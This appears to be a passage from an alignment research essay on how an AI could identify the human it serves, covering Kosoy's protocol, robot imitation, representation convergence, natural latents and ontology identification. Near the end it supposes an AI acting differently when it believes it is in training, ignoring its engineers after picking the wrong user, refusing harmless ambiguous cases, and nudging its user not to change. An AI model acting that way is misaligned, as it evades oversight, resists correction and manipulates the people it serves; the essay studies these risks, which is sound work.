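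According to the overview, detecting a person is hard because it is unclear what counts as her inputs and outputs. They could be light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical signals at the surface of the brain, and it is unclear whether her inner speech should count. Engineers could attach sensors to her muscles, but the AI might then learn to identify the sensors instead of the muscles. The protocol's general definition of an agent is meant to settle these questions, though Kosoy does not yet know what that definition would imply for people in practice.

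The revision also responds to an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent wants, because a goal that rewards exactly its actual behaviour always fits. The length of that goal's description should count against it, as with the list of egg places. But a reader of PreDCA noticed a case where this can fail. Suppose the woman uses either hand for each egg, so each egg involves two binary choices. Sorting by colour explains one of them, and "do whatever this brain would do" explains both. The second goal takes an enormous number of bits to describe, but that number doesn't grow as she sorts more eggs. If the random policies pick every action with equal probability, the second goal will eventually score higher than sorting by colour.

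In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent's score can't exceed the length of the shortest description of its policy, however many eggs it sorts. The goal of copying her brain takes about as long to describe as her policy does, so it scores close to zero. This removes the loophole but doesn't prove that only one sensible goal remains. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two goals, the goals must be equivalent in a certain sense. According to a note added later, the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions might be true. According to another note, the monotonicity problem seems to have a satisfactory solution.

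In the overview's example, the AI starts up in a room with one person. She can read everything it writes on a screen, and it can watch her through a camera. For a while, no other agent has such a tight causal loop with it, which is how it identifies her as the user. It then takes her goals as they were before it began to influence her. The method has not yet been extended to groups of people.

The designers still choose the user in this version, by deciding who sits in the room. Suppose a company builds an assistant for an elderly man and an engineer tests it first. Under the definition, the user would be the engineer, unless her goals included letting the man take over. The designers would also have to keep out other software that could qualify as a user. If a monitoring program reads every word the AI writes, responds faster than the engineer and counts as an agent, the AI would find two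 users and discard the hypothesis, even though it is true.

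## What the robotics results show about identifying the human

Kosoy's revised protocol still relies on its designers to decide who is in the room with the machine. Robot imitation also relies on designers, and it often works. Does its success tell us anything about a machine that has to find its human in a model nobody designed? None of the works discussed so far makes this comparison explicitly. Assistance games come closest, since they grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, but they start with the human player already labelled. Alignment researchers who worry about the missing label mostly write about other examples, such as diamonds, trees and ghosts. The arguments below are therefore an original attempt at the comparison.

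### The information that people supplied

The most direct argument against carrying the results over has two premises.

1. Every robotics method that worked relied on people to pick out the demonstrator or to fix part of the correspondence.
2. Nobody can do this for a model that the machine learned itself, because nobody knows which of its variables stand for people.

The table sets out the evidence for the first premise.

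| Method | What it finds by itself | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Body fitting (SAM 3D Body) | The pose of a person in a picture | A crop around the right person, joint labels, a digital human body |
| Latent actions (LAPO) | Codes for what changes between frames | Some true actions, and video in which little else moves |
| Schur's theorem | Actions and their effects, up to relabelling | Who the demonstrator is in each recording, and the number of actions |
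| Reward from a feature extractor (Stadie and colleagues) | Features that ignore colour and some camera changes | Labels for expert, non-expert and environment |
| XIRL | The stages of a task | Successful videos of one task |
| Task alignment (Kim and colleagues) | Maps between states and between actions | Recordings of the same tasks in both bodies |
| Gromov-Wasserstein matching (Fickinger and colleagues) | A matching up to an isometry | The demonstrator's recording, and a distance measure for each body |
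| Co-training (Kareer and colleagues) | Which human scenes match which robot scenes | The part of the hand that matches the gripper, and related robot tasks |

The robotics results support the first premise well. Fickinger and colleagues' method needs the least supervision, since it uses no robot demonstrations or paired tasks, but someone still chose whose movements to record.

The second premise is too strong. People may be unable to label the machine's variables, but they can label its camera clips by whether the woman appears in them. The machine can then search for the part of its model that fits those labels, without anyone having to understand the model first. LAPO's codes also had no known meaning until about 200 labelled steps connected them to game controls.

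The formal results also suggest that a few labels can resolve much of the ambiguity. One labelled press of the remote control determines which code means "press", and one randomly chosen pair is enough in Shrestha and colleagues' theorem. If each label rules out half of the remaining wrong candidates, 20 labels reduce a million candidates to about one.

But a label need not rule out half of the candidates. Shrestha and colleagues' single pair works because a wrong map disagrees with the right one almost everywhere. The worrying candidates for "the human" are harder to rule out because they agree with the right answer almost everywhere. Suppose the machine could be serving either the woman or whoever is logged in to her account, and someone else uses the account on one day in 200. There is then a 78% chance ($0.995^{50}$) that labels from 50 randomly chosen days won't separate the two. One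 label from a day when someone else used the account would separate them, but somebody has to think of the account first to know to look for such a day.

So a few labels could identify a "human" in an unfamiliar model if the model's structure had already narrowed the candidates to a few and people knew how those candidates differ. Some researchers expect this narrowing to happen without anyone arranging it.

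### Whether capable models share our concepts

The optimistic argument is that "human" is such a useful concept for predicting our world that any capable model will contain it. Labels would then only have to choose among a handful of sensible candidates. When a better model replaced the old one, the concept would be in the new model as well. This bundles together three claims that need different evidence:

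- The concept exists in the model.
- Somebody can locate it there.
- It picks out the right people in unusual cases.

The first claim is hardly in doubt for current language models, since a model that can discuss people must represent them somehow. *Asking without Telling* (2020) reports signs of this in BERT and ELMo, two early and much weaker language models. It describes a classifier that learned from the models' internal features using only yes-or-no labels, but had to sort its inputs into unnamed subclasses before answering. Some of these subclasses matched familiar categories, including whether a name belonged to a person.

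Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the much bolder proposal that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Two models count as having the same representation if they agree on which inputs are similar. If a language model treats the words "apple" and "orange" as close, a vision model should treat pictures of the two fruits as equally close. They expect convergence mainly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

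They also derive what the shared representation would be in an idealised world. There, the similarity between two events equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}+\text{const}.$$

If eggs and cartons each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, they appear together 50 times as often as they would by chance, so a learner would give them similar representations whether it learned from text or from pictures. Hands and faces would get similar representations for the same reason, which is roughly how a model might arrive at "human" without a label.

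### Testing the Platonic hypothesis

The main test compares nearest neighbours. Take $n$ pictures with captions, find the $k$ pictures closest to each picture in a vision model, find the $k$ captions closest to each caption in a language model, and count the overlap:

$$s=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)\big| .$$

Huh and colleagues used $n=1{,}024$ and $k=10$, and found more overlap with better language models.

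Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures (between one and two shared neighbours out of ten) to 0.008 with 15 million (about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures tested). Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 or more. In one example of the mismatch, given a photograph of a car, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make.

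The overlap stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of pictures instead of the nearest ten pictures. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000, so agreement at that scale is enough to distinguish people from objects such as egg cartons, but not to distinguish a woman from her sister.

The results of the tests on photographs sorted into categories are less one-sided than this suggests. With detailed captions, agreement between language and vision models on the ordering of distances within a category was 77% to 85% of the agreement among vision models. For the layout of the categories themselves, the figure was about 84%. So language and vision models share some fine structure, at least when the text describes the picture well.

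Other researchers disagree about what else converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more similar by chance, because they have more dimensions and their extra layers give researchers more pairs of layers to search for a good match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how similar the models still looked. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

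You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the agreement extends beyond neighbours. They linked all the inputs in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length that connects everything, and found that the trees of more capable models also share more links. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that every such tree contains each input's link to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the new measure mostly captures the same agreement as the old one. But they also defend the original hypothesis against Gröger and colleagues, arguing that searching for the best pair of layers and then correcting for the search can remove a real trend. When they fixed the layers in advance, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language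 model. They consider it an open question whether the full geometry converges.

For identifying a human, the collapse of the finer neighbourhoods is a bigger problem than the dispute over distances. Two models can give different distances between a person and a chimpanzee and still put the boundary between them in the same place. But a machine that serves one person has to distinguish her from people very like her, and it needs the finer neighbourhoods to do that.

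It is also unclear why the agreement arises. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained models were. It attributes the convergence that remains after training to shared architecture and data, and finds it concentrated in the early processing of the input, before the model reaches a decision. If that is right, we can infer little from today's models about a successor with a different architecture, which is the case that matters when a machine replaces its model of the world.

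### What a guarantee would require

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is closely related to the Platonic one. It holds that the structure of the world leads very different minds to learn certain concepts in common. *The Pragmascope Idea* proposes testing this by training two networks with different architectures on the same data, then trying to translate the internal concepts of one into those of the other.

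Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when such a translation must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with hidden variables of their own. Each agent's hidden variable $\Lambda$ must account for everything the observations have in common:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

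Wentworth and Lorell call Alice's variable *natural* if, in addition, either observation alone is enough to determine it. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, one chunk gives us no further information about another. They prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's variable accounts for everything the two observations share, so it must contain any information that both reveal.

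Let $X_1$ be Monday's video of a kitchen and $X_2$ Tuesday's. If each video alone determines who the woman at the counter is, then Bob's hidden variable is guaranteed to determine who she is too, however his model works. The guarantee fails if she has an identical twin whom neither video can rule out. It also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the videos, but the AI we worry about may predict them better than we do.

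The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bob has a concept of the woman. His hidden variable could be Monday's raw video, which accounts for everything the two videos share because it contains all of one of them. The raw video determines who the woman is, but no separate part of it represents her. The theorem guarantees that the hidden variable contains this information but puts no limit on how hard it is to extract. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, criticizes work in this area more generally for tying its mathematics too loosely to concrete examples.

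### Locating the concept

Interpretability researchers look for a concept in a network by proposing a map from its internal activity to the variables of a simple algorithm. To test the map, they take the activity thought to represent one variable when the network processes one input, copy it into the network as it processes another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

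Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map matches the two, so this test is uninformative unless the map is restricted. On the task of working out who receives something in a sentence, they also found maps that passed every intervention test on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

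A map can match a network's internal states to the right answers even when the network has learned nothing. If a random network gives each of 1,000 pictures a different internal state, we can list the states and mark the 480 that came from pictures of the woman. The list is right about all 1,000 pictures but can't be used to classify a new one. The three-cell example had the same problem. Its correspondence allowed too much freedom, so useless relations passed.

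Researchers usually limit themselves to linear maps, which prevents such tricks but would miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way. But Sutter and colleagues needed less complex maps for a perfect match as training progressed, so training seems to make concepts easier to find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests judging a proposed match by whether it predicts behaviour on new versions of a task, which is close to Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's advice for choosing between correspondences in animals. This test would immediately rule out the list of 1,000 states, but it would rule out "whoever is logged in" only if one of the new versions involved a borrowed account.

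Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* adds a difficulty on the human side. What we want depends on variables in our own model of the world, such as whether other people are really happy, rather than on what we see. The problem is to find what those variables correspond to in another model, if anything. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy, for example, has a goal that no accurate model can represent as intended. "Human" is much more likely to have a counterpart, because people, like trees, form a repeating pattern that helps with prediction in almost any model. But one person's idea of who counts as human, or as the same person after a severe brain injury, may rest on distinctions that are absent from a better model.

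### Unusual cases

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the best case for optimism about unusual cases. The author expects an advanced AI to invent strange concepts in physics and mathematics but to keep everyday ones like "dog" and "person". Once a system can pick out dogs reliably, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. Even so, the author worries that a shift could lead an AI to stop believing that there are such things as human beings, and says it's unclear how likely this is.

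I find the argument convincing for an adult standing in a kitchen, but much weaker for a patient in a coma, an embryo or a detailed computer simulation of a person. A model keeps our concept of a human because that concept predicts well, and in these cases the choice of category makes little difference to prediction. For example, the simulation will produce the same outputs whether or not we call it human.

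Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state switches on both for people and for convincing videos of people, it is unclear whether it stands for "person" or for "person or convincing video". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses this problem to challenge the Platonic hypothesis and argues that convergence needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about. Two models whose states both respond to people and videos would agree perfectly, yet both could be wrong for our purposes. The television in the kitchen posed the same problem for a robot, and more agreement between models would not solve it there either.

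### Errors that nobody sees

A bad correspondence between human and robot bodies usually causes a visible error, such as an egg placed in the wrong carton, so engineers know to change the map or collect more data. The third argument is that a machine serving the wrong human shows no such error, because it is still helping somebody and looks helpful to anyone who checks.

This contrast makes robotics look better than it is. A robot using a map that swaps left and right packs eggs perfectly until someone moves the carton, and learned rewards gave high scores to the robot whose lid hit the bowl. Engineers routinely risk getting good scores from a robot that is copying the wrong thing, and they find these errors by watching the robot themselves or by changing the conditions.

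Developers could run some of these tests on a machine that serves a person. They could lend her account to a colleague, put her sister in the kitchen, or play a recording of her voice while she's out, and see whose wishes the machine follows. These tests should catch most simple mix-ups, and they take so little effort that a developer would have little excuse for skipping them.

They don't catch everything, though. In an example from *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks which worlds they prefer. In some of those worlds a genocide is under way in a remote country, but few of the pictures show it. People rank the worlds by what they see, so the AI may conclude that they object to seeing mass graves in the news but not to the graves themselves. Every answer was honest, and nothing in the exchange looked like a mistake. In a related example,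 we care whether people we will never meet are happy, but nothing we do affects them, so our behaviour contains no evidence that we care. If the machine's category of "human" left those people out, no test in the kitchen would reveal it.

Two further differences strengthen the argument. First, an AI might behave differently when it believes it is in training, whereas an egg-packing robot has no such beliefs. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises this possibility about an AI's answers to questions. Second, noticing an error may not be enough to correct it. A robot that packs eggs badly won't resist retraining, but an AI built to Kosoy's proposal might ignore its engineers if it had identified the wrong user.

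So the difference in visibility is real but smaller than the argument assumes, and what happens after the discovery may matter more.

### Where the extra information comes from

If people can label only the easy cases, something else has to settle the hard ones. Alignment researchers have debated what that could be under the name "automated ontology identification". In their standard example, an AI predicts what the cameras in a vault will record. A second program, the reporter, reads the AI's internal calculations and reports whether a diamond is still in the vault. People label the cases they can judge, perhaps those in which the vault uses only one of its mechanisms. The reporter must also handle cases that nobody can judge from the video.

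One group of researchers set two requirements. The reporter must never answer yes when the truth is no, and it must answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set. This sounds modest. But if $B_0$ is the set of cases in which people can safely say yes and $B_1$ the set in which the reporter says yes, then

$$B_0\cup B_1$$

also contains no false yes, and it is larger than $B_0$. We can add the new cases to the training data, find another reporter for the larger set, and repeat. If a suitable reporter always turns up, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

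The researchers suspect that no method could meet both requirements using only labels that record plain facts about easy cases, but they haven't proved it. In strange enough situations, people have to decide how to extend a concept, and they decide according to what they care about. Suppose surgery turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy but then starves, because it can no longer digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. Whether a reflection matters therefore depends on what we want from dogs and diamonds, and the labels don't contain that information. A learner that matches two tasks by their structure lacks it too.

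Critics made two replies that bear on the human. One is that the puzzle comes from assuming the missing information is already there. The AI can keep finding suitable reporters only if it already computes something close to the right answer in every larger set of cases, including the strange ones. I think this reply is correct, because the extra information would have to come from the AI's own model, which learned from far more data than the labels. But the result then depends on whether that model classifies cases as we would, and the evidence for this is weakest in the strange cases.

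The other reply is that the reporter needn't answer every question. It can output "ambiguous" when the diamond has turned to dust, and the AI can choose plans in which the diamond is clearly still there. The group objected that determining when to stop answering also requires knowledge of what people value. A very cautious reporter might avoid this problem by refusing all cases unlike its training data, but it would also refuse many harmless ones.

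That drawback may be acceptable for diamonds, but it is harder to accept for people. A patient in a coma still needs help even if a machine classifies her as "ambiguous". A machine that prefers plans in which it can clearly recognise its user also has a reason to discourage her from changing in ways that would make her harder to recognise, even if she wants to change.
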